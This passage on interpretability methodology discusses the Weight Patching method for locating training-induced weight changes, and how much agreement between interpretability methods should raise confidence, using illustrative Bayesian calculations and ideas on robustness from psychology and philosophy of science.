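*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weight changes that gave a model a new ability during training. The method copies one component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into a base model with the same architecture, then runs both models on the same input. Ordinary activation patching instead keeps the weights fixed and varies the input.

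For an attention head, they copy the query and output matrices. They leave out the key and value matrices, which several heads may share, so the test misses changes that training made only to those matrices. For an MLP neuron, they copy its three sets of weights: two that determine how active it is and one that determines what it writes.

The behaviours come from a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as replying entirely in English capitals. A single next token is weak evidence of whether a model will follow such an instruction throughout a reply, so Sun and colleagues measure an internal state instead. At one chosen layer, they compare the tuned model's residual stream on prompts with and without the instruction, and call the average difference the anchor vector. A model's score F is the similarity of its own state to this vector. As in activation patching, the effect of copying a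 component is the share of a gap that it closes, and here the gap is the difference in F between the two models.

For comparison, they also insert the component's activation from the tuned model, using the same input and the same score.

Activation patching and Weight Patching can rank the same components differently. Suppose training changed ten early neurons so that each now supplies a tenth of a signal, which an unchanged attention head collects and passes on. Inserting the head's activation restores the whole signal, while inserting one neuron's activation restores a tenth, so activation patching ranks the head first. Copying one neuron's weights also restores a tenth, but copying the head's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models, so Weight Patching ranks the head last.

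Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B on the capitals task. Activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, Weight Patching mainly identified neurons in early layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. The researchers infer a hierarchy in which early neurons carry the instruction, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. These roles were similar across six tasks, although the individual components mostly differed.

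To link the two lists, they traced which neurons feed into the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. On average across tasks and heads, about 35 per cent of the traced neurons also appeared on the Weight Patching list. The tracing multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by a gradient that comes from the same anchor score, so the method itself produces some of this overlap.

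"Source" is also relative to the pair of models, so a component that both models need but training left unchanged always scores zero. Scores for individual neurons also do not capture how the early neurons acted together. Performance collapsed once enough of them were gone, even though no single neuron accounted for the collapse.

Testing every neuron exactly is slow, so Sun and colleagues also offer a fast version. For each weight θ in the component, it multiplies the change from training by a gradient and adds up the results:

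Σ Δθ · ∂F/∂θ

This is the first-order approximation behind attribution patching, applied to weights instead of activations, and it has the same weakness. If a neuron's contribution is the product of three weights and training doubles each from 1 to 2, the contribution rises from 1 to 8, but the approximation gives 4.

| Model | Top 20 heads shared with the exact test | Top 1,000 neurons shared | Exact test of all neurons | Fast version |
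|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the largest model, the fast version misses about half of the top neurons. Sun and colleagues use it to shortlist components and then test only those exactly, so any it misses stay undiscovered. The same happens when attribution patching is used to make the shortlist.

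They also used the scores to merge specialised models, giving each model more weight in the components where it scored highest. This produced the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. The advantage came from the instruction-following benchmark that also supplied the six tasks. Without that benchmark, the method fell slightly behind the best rival in all three of those combinations.

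### Does finding a component show where to edit?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that where causal tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit to change it. Causal tracing is an early form of activation patching used on facts.

Patching and editing need not agree, because patching is used to find the layer that supplies a fact, while a successful edit shows only that a layer can control the answer. Suppose layer 5 supplies the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while layer 15 receives the tower's name but adds nothing about its location. Patching will point to layer 5, but a researcher can still edit layer 15 to respond to the tower's name with a large boost for "Rome", which overrides the signal from layer 5. Makelov and colleagues' later result on ROME supports this explanation.

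Sun and colleagues give another reason for a mismatch: activation patching can favour a component that only collects signals from elsewhere. When they copied the top 5 per cent of components into the base model, those chosen by Weight Patching restored more of the behaviour than those chosen by activation patching. So localisation can guide a change to the weights if it concerns weights. But this test transplants weights, which are also what Weight Patching scores, and it gives little evidence about writing a new fact into a model.

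Parameter decomposition is a more direct way to turn an explanation into an edit. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one part of their language model writes, and the model's predictions of emoticons changed as they intended. They present this as a proof of concept.

If researchers use data to choose a weight edit, the edit depends on prompts even before anyone tests it. Khemais, for example, uses data to estimate the directions he removes from the weights. The edit applies to every future input, but researchers see its effect only on the inputs they try.

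### Caught, partly caught or shared

The table compares the four kinds of weight evidence by the failures they avoid. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above and in earlier sections, since nobody has measured these overlaps directly.

Bounds do best because a wrong explanation makes them looser. But they don't reveal backups. A proof that the intact network is accurate can treat a dormant backup as harmless without establishing what it would do if another head failed. Bounds are also feasible only for very small networks, so for language models this column describes what they might catch in future.

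Parameter decomposition is partly protected against dormant directions. The illusory direction in the two-coordinate example worked by adding a signal that the model never produces, whereas removing weights mostly takes away signals that it does produce. But removing one of two parts that cancel each other can also create an unusual state. Edits don't have this protection, because they can write a new signal into any layer.

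| Failure | Static reading | Bounds over all inputs | Parameter decomposition | Edits tested on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input coverage | caught | caught | shared | shared |
| Off-distribution activations | partly caught: inserts nothing, but may assume inputs that a head never receives | caught | partly caught: tests many combinations of parts, but is not robust to the worst | shared |
| Dormant directions | partly caught: shows what later layers can read, but not what varies | caught | partly caught | shared |
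| Backups | partly caught: shows the ability, but not when the model uses it | shared | partly caught: only if some training input needs the backup | shared |
| Additive decomposition | shared, except in bilinear layers | caught: unexplained interactions loosen the bound | partly caught: detects cancelling parts | shared |
| Labels chosen by the researcher | shared | partly caught: a wrong account gives a loose bound, but so can a crude proof | shared | shared |

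## How much should agreement between methods raise confidence?

When two methods share a failure, a positive result from the second is worth less. Bayes' rule shows how much less. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

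### An illustrative calculation

The rates in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for these methods. Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.30 to a claim about a head before testing it. The odds are then 3 to 7, or 0.43. Two activation-space methods each give a positive result 90 per cent of the time when a claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so it raises the odds to 1.93, a probability of 0.66.

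If the methods' errors are independent, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, and the probability reaches 0.90. If the errors are correlated, the researcher needs the probability that both results are positive. For tests that are positive with probabilities a and b, it is

P(both positive) = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results among claims that are all true, or all false. With ρ = 0.8 in both groups:

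- if the claim is true: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.882
- if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.168

The combined likelihood ratio is then 5.25 instead of 20.25, and the second method raises the probability by 3 percentage points, to 0.69, instead of by 24.

Suppose we instead use a weaker test based on the weights. True claims pass it only 70 per cent of the time and false claims pass it 30 per cent of the time, but its errors are independent.

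| Results | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| one activation method positive | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| both activation methods positive, errors independent | 20.25 | 0.90 |
| both activation methods positive, correlation 0.8 | 5.25 | 0.69 |
| one activation method and the weight test positive | 10.5 | 0.82 |
| one activation method positive, weight test negative | 1.93 | 0.45 |
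| both activation methods positive (correlation 0.8), weight test negative | 2.25 | 0.49 |

The weak weight-based test raises confidence more than the strong activation-based one when the errors of the two activation methods correlate above about 0.25. This depends on the weak test's errors being independent of the first method's. If they correlate at only 0.3, a positive result raises the probability to 0.71 instead of 0.82. A negative result lowers the probability from 0.66 to 0.45, which is still above the starting point of 0.30, because the test misses 30 per cent of true claims.

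A negative result from the second activation method would have a larger effect, lowering the probability to 0.19 whatever the correlation. Correlation makes such a disagreement rarer by the same factor for true and false claims, so the factor cancels. After one positive result, the second method has a 34 per cent chance of disagreeing if the errors are independent, but only 7 per cent if they correlate at 0.8. The weight test has a 44 per cent chance of disagreeing. At a correlation of 0.8, the second activation method's result is so predictable that a researcher should expect to learn little from running it.

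Two positive results are weaker evidence when the methods tend to endorse the same false claims. If their results have a correlation of 0.8 on false claims only, two positives give a 67 per cent probability that the claim is true, compared with 90 per cent if the same correlation holds on true claims only. Two negative results are weaker evidence when the methods tend to miss the same true claims. Two negatives lower the probability to 0.7 per cent if the errors are independent, but only to 4.4 per cent at a correlation of 0.8, which is little better than the 5.1 per cent from one negative. The same problem arises when someone dismisses a dormant backup because ablation and attribution patching both score it near zero.

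The calculation goes wrong in the part that *Evaluating Explanations* calls co-explanation. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an explanation makes several observations together than it would if they were independent. In the example, two positive results are 1.09 times as likely as independence implies if the claim is true, but 4.2 times as likely if it is false. Co-explanation normally counts in an explanation's favour, and here it favours the hypothesis that the claim is false and the methods share a flaw.

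### Agreement compared with what?

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) calls agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different methods validity, and treats the two as regions of one continuum. Campbell and Fiske also ask that two methods agree more when they measure the same thing than when they measure different things. They call this discriminant validity, and interpretability researchers rarely check for it.

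One of their examples concerns attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers, measured by interview and by a check-list of traits. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, but much of that seems to have come from measuring both by interview rather than from a general attitude to authority. The interview and the check-list correlated at only 0.40 on fathers and −0.10 on bosses.

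For circuits, tasks take the place of traits. Suppose patching and weight reading each identify 20 heads for IOI and share 12 of them. If the patching list for IOI also shares 11 heads with the weight-reading list for Greater-Than, most of the agreement is not specific to IOI. Both methods may tend to select heads with large outputs.

This comparison helps even when the methods are not fully independent. If a shared bias raises agreement on every pair of tasks, the difference between matched and mismatched pairs is still visible. Campbell and Fiske thought such relative evidence might be all one could hope for. But the comparison can mislead when applied to circuits, because a head that really serves both tasks will look like a bias of the method. Psychologists have not fully solved this problem either. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which extends the matrix, reports that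 later statistical models of it do not clearly distinguish trait from method.

### Independent lies

Philosophers of science call a result robust if researchers can detect it in diverse ways. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes this as using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. In his view, all forms of robustness analysis aim to separate the real from the artefact. They all need methods that are at least partly independent. He argues for adding methods because, if each of n methods independently misleads with probability p, all of them mislead together with probability pⁿ. Three such methods that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would all be wrong together 0.8 per cent of the time.

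If several methods share an assumption that misleads all of them when it is false, the chance that they are all wrong can't fall below the chance that the assumption is false. For example, if the assumption is false in 10 per cent of cases and each method is wrong in 20 per cent overall, three methods will all be wrong in about 10.1 per cent of cases, provided their other errors are independent. A hundred methods would still all be wrong in 10 per cent.

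The best-known version of the idea comes from the population biologist Richard Levins, who proposed in 1966 treating a problem with several simplified models that share one biological assumption and differ in their simplifications. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober replied in 1993 that models that must share an assumption are not independent, so a result from one makes the same result from another more likely (recounted by Schupbach in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*).

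Orzack and Sober are right about the probabilities, but Levins wanted the models to share the assumption under study. His method fails when the models also share a simplification that nobody varied. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they use noising, zero ablation and EAP on one set of IOI sentences. They should apply all three methods to the same language model, but the agreement between methods may depend on the shared sentences.

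Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong standard even in Wimsatt's form, which requires only that methods fail independently. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. Brown tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals, and all of them jiggled too. These experiments used the same liquid, suspension method and surroundings, so one fault could have spoiled them all. They were still worth doing because the other pollen ruled out a peculiarity of one plant, and the minerals ruled out a vital force. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited the persistence of the motion through such changes as evidence for movement inside the liquid.

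In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach takes an alternative account from Paul Horwich's work, in which diverse evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival explanations. On this account, a new experiment should succeed if the favoured explanation is right and fail if a particular rival is right. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* reaches a compatible conclusion about scientific models. It argues that a strict form of independence has to be violated where robustness adds confidence step by step.

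The experiment that found an illusory direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP would have worked on new names and templates whether the direction was real or not, so repeating it could not expose the illusion. Replacing the whole MLP did expose it, even though that test used the same prompts, score and kind of intervention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim has a probability of 0.66 after one positive result, and that the remaining 0.34 is split into 0.24 for an illusory direction and 0.10 for all other errors. Suppose also that replacing the whole component has an effect 90 per cent of the time if the direction is real, 5 per cent if it is illusory, and 90 per cent in the other false cases. If the replacement does have an effect, the probability of the claim rises to 0.85, which is higher than after the independent weight test. But the other errors are now the main source of doubt,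 at 0.13, and repeating the replacement would not rule them out.

### A standard for "triangulated" claims

Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned project website from May 2026, turns these ideas into grades for claims about circuits. The grades in its *Verdicts* are, from lowest to highest, "proposed", "causally suggestive", "mechanistically supported", "triangulated" and "validated". A claim's weakest area limits its grade, so good causal evidence cannot compensate for unreliable measurement. Two further verdicts, "underdetermined" and "disconfirmed", are outside the scale.

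Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* requires a triangulated claim to have support from at least two methods whose assumptions do not overlap. Researchers must report how much the circuits found by each method overlap, identify the parts that every method found, and test the claim on prompts or model sizes beyond the original ones. They must also state at least three independent predictions and confirm two of them by different methods. The claim loses its grade if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. Agreement between mean and resample ablation counts as closer to replication than to triangulation.

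It is hard to decide which methods count as independent. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* sorts methods into families of evidence and accepts agreement between families. It classes activation patching as "causal" and DAS as "representational", so agreement between them would pass, although both patch activations on prompts that the researcher chose. Elsewhere, the site warns that two patching methods share an assumption, and it also warns about "pipeline convergence", in which one method's output feeds the other. Wang and colleagues' weight check is partly a case of this, because patching had already selected the heads they checked.

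Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit gives an overlap of about 0.61 between activation patching and weight analysis. It marks the number as an estimate, leaves the comparisons with other tasks blank, and notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. The number illustrates how to fill in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding. Another page on the site gives a similar example, which it openly presents as hypothetical. If a weight classifier found 20 of the 26 IOI heads and 4 others, the overlap would be 20/30, or 0.67.

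In contrast, the project's own comparison found an overlap of about 0 between the circuits identified by weight analysis and by EAP. Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* therefore rates both the IOI and the subject–verb agreement circuits "underdetermined", whereas the IOI case study rates its circuit "causally suggestive". Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported". The IOI case study also mistakes the 87 per cent faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for the damage from ablating the circuit. The site's criteria are useful, but its verdicts need checking.

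*Mechanistic Validity*'s strongest candidate for triangulation is the induction head. Its *Case Study* cites evidence from attention patterns, the QK matrices, changes during training, searches in other models, and ablation, though it acknowledges that a systematic comparison is missing. Attention patterns and ablation both rely on forward passes, so the five sources are not fully independent. But the QK matrices can be examined without running the model on any prompt, and they could have contradicted the account but did not.

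### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask researchers to write down what the calculation needs. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow from econometrics the practice of stating identification assumptions, the conditions under which data would establish a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal route, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel route, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score does not establish any of these, and Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper reports the score as though it did.

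They propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

If two papers included such lists, readers could quickly see where the papers' methods could fail together. Critics might object that the lists will become boilerplate, a risk Lin and Liu accept.

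Their evidence that the practice is missing is weaker than their case for adopting it. One coder read ten papers, chosen because they were prominent or recent, and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, although six discussed assumptions partially. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, and three did so with caveats. In a further audit of 30 papers, two coders also found no dedicated section, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section could not appear. They agreed only 57 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.26) on how far papers disclosed assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for stated assumptions, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements.

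The ten-paper audit also records no test that could have falsified the IOI circuit, although Wang and colleagues ran one. They did a worst-case search for heads to remove, and the circuit performed badly.

### Matching claims to evidence

Some claims remain unsupported however many methods agree. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Position*, sort claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a claim on the lowest rung is that an activation correlates with refusal. A claim on the middle rung is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A claim on the top rung is that changing the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it did not refuse. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one, so even twenty probes that all decode "refusal" from a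 layer don't show that the model uses that information.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and to say which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. Researchers often have evidence for "a circuit" but claim to have found "the circuit". If patching and path patching both show that some heads can restore the right name, the results support the existence of a sufficient circuit, but neither result tests whether it is the only one.

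In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. They call these gaps "potential" because the annotators assigned claims to rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely.

Counterfactual questions, their top rung, are also easier to answer for a network than for a patient. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without an ablation, whereas nobody can give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. The researcher must still specify what else to hold fixed, as path patching requires. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching answers a counterfactual question in a transformer.

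### Three objections to counting agreement

The calculation depends on the correlation between the methods' errors, which hardly anyone has measured. Without that measurement, two positive results in the example could justify a confidence anywhere from 0.66, if the methods always err together, to 0.90, if they err independently. A researcher who thinks correlations of 0 and 0.8 are equally likely should have a confidence of 0.78. The calculation is more useful for comparing possible second tests than for assigning a confidence to a published circuit.

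Methods may also measure different things. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* compares heads to brain regions, which can be physically connected without exchanging information during a given task. Similarly, if weight reading finds that a head can copy names and patching finds no effect on the tested prompts, both may be right. It would be a mistake to count the patching result as evidence that the head can't copy names. Splitting the claim into what the head can do and what it does on those prompts, and updating confidence in each separately, avoids this mistake.

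The last objection concerns the "robust core", the components that every method finds. Being in the core is good evidence that a component belongs to the true circuit, but being left out is poor evidence that it doesn't. For example, suppose that the invented rates from earlier still hold and that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to the true circuit.

| Heads kept | True members found (of 26) | Others included (of 118) |
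|---|---|---|
| positive on the activation method | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| positive on both the activation method and the weight test | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| positive on either | 25.2 | 51.9 |

Requiring agreement removes most of the false members but also discards 7 of the 23 true ones that the activation method found. Requiring a third method to agree would discard more. In practice, the losses will be uneven and will include dormant backups. The core may also not work as a circuit, since it can lack a connection that only one method found. Researchers should therefore still report components found by a single method, but label them unconfirmed and name the method.

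### Choosing a second method

Schupbach's account and the calculation both suggest choosing the test most likely to give a different answer if the first result is wrong.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the prompts it covers. Say whether it concerns what a component can do, what it does, or whether it is the only component that does it.
2. List the ways in which the first method could have given its result if the claim were false, and put the likeliest first.
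3. For that error, find a test that should give one answer if the claim is true and another if the error occurred. It may share everything else with the first method.
4. Before running the test, write down which result would lower confidence.
5. Run both methods on a different task and on a network with random weights. If they agree as well there, their agreement on the original claim counts for little.
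6. Return to the list and repeat with the likeliest error that remains.

The table applies the third and fourth steps to errors described in earlier sections.

| First result | Likely error | Second test | Result that should change the researcher's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| attribution patching gives a head a high score | the gradient misjudges a large change | exact patching | little effect |
| patching a trained direction changes the answer | the direction is dormant | replace the whole component, and check which directions later matrices can read | no effect, or a direction they cannot read |
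| ablating a head does little | another head covers for it, or it is itself a backup | remove the suspected partners, then ablate it again | much more damage |
| patching a head does little | the two prompts share what the head detects | change the corrupted prompt, and read the head's QK and OV matrices | an effect, or matrices suited to the task |
| separate scores add up to a circuit | the components interact | patch them as a group | a joint effect far from the sum |
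| the matrices show that a head copies names | the head never attends to names in practice | record its attention and patch it on varied prompts | no attention to names and no effect |

Only two of the six rows use the weights for the second test, and in the last row, forward passes instead expose a mistake in reading the weights. For a gradient error, exact patching takes less work than weight analysis and is more decisive, even though it belongs to the same family as the method it checks. Weight evidence is the better choice when the most likely error is in the prompts or the inserted values. If no available test would separate the claim from a rival that remains plausible, the claim is underdetermined, however many methods agree.
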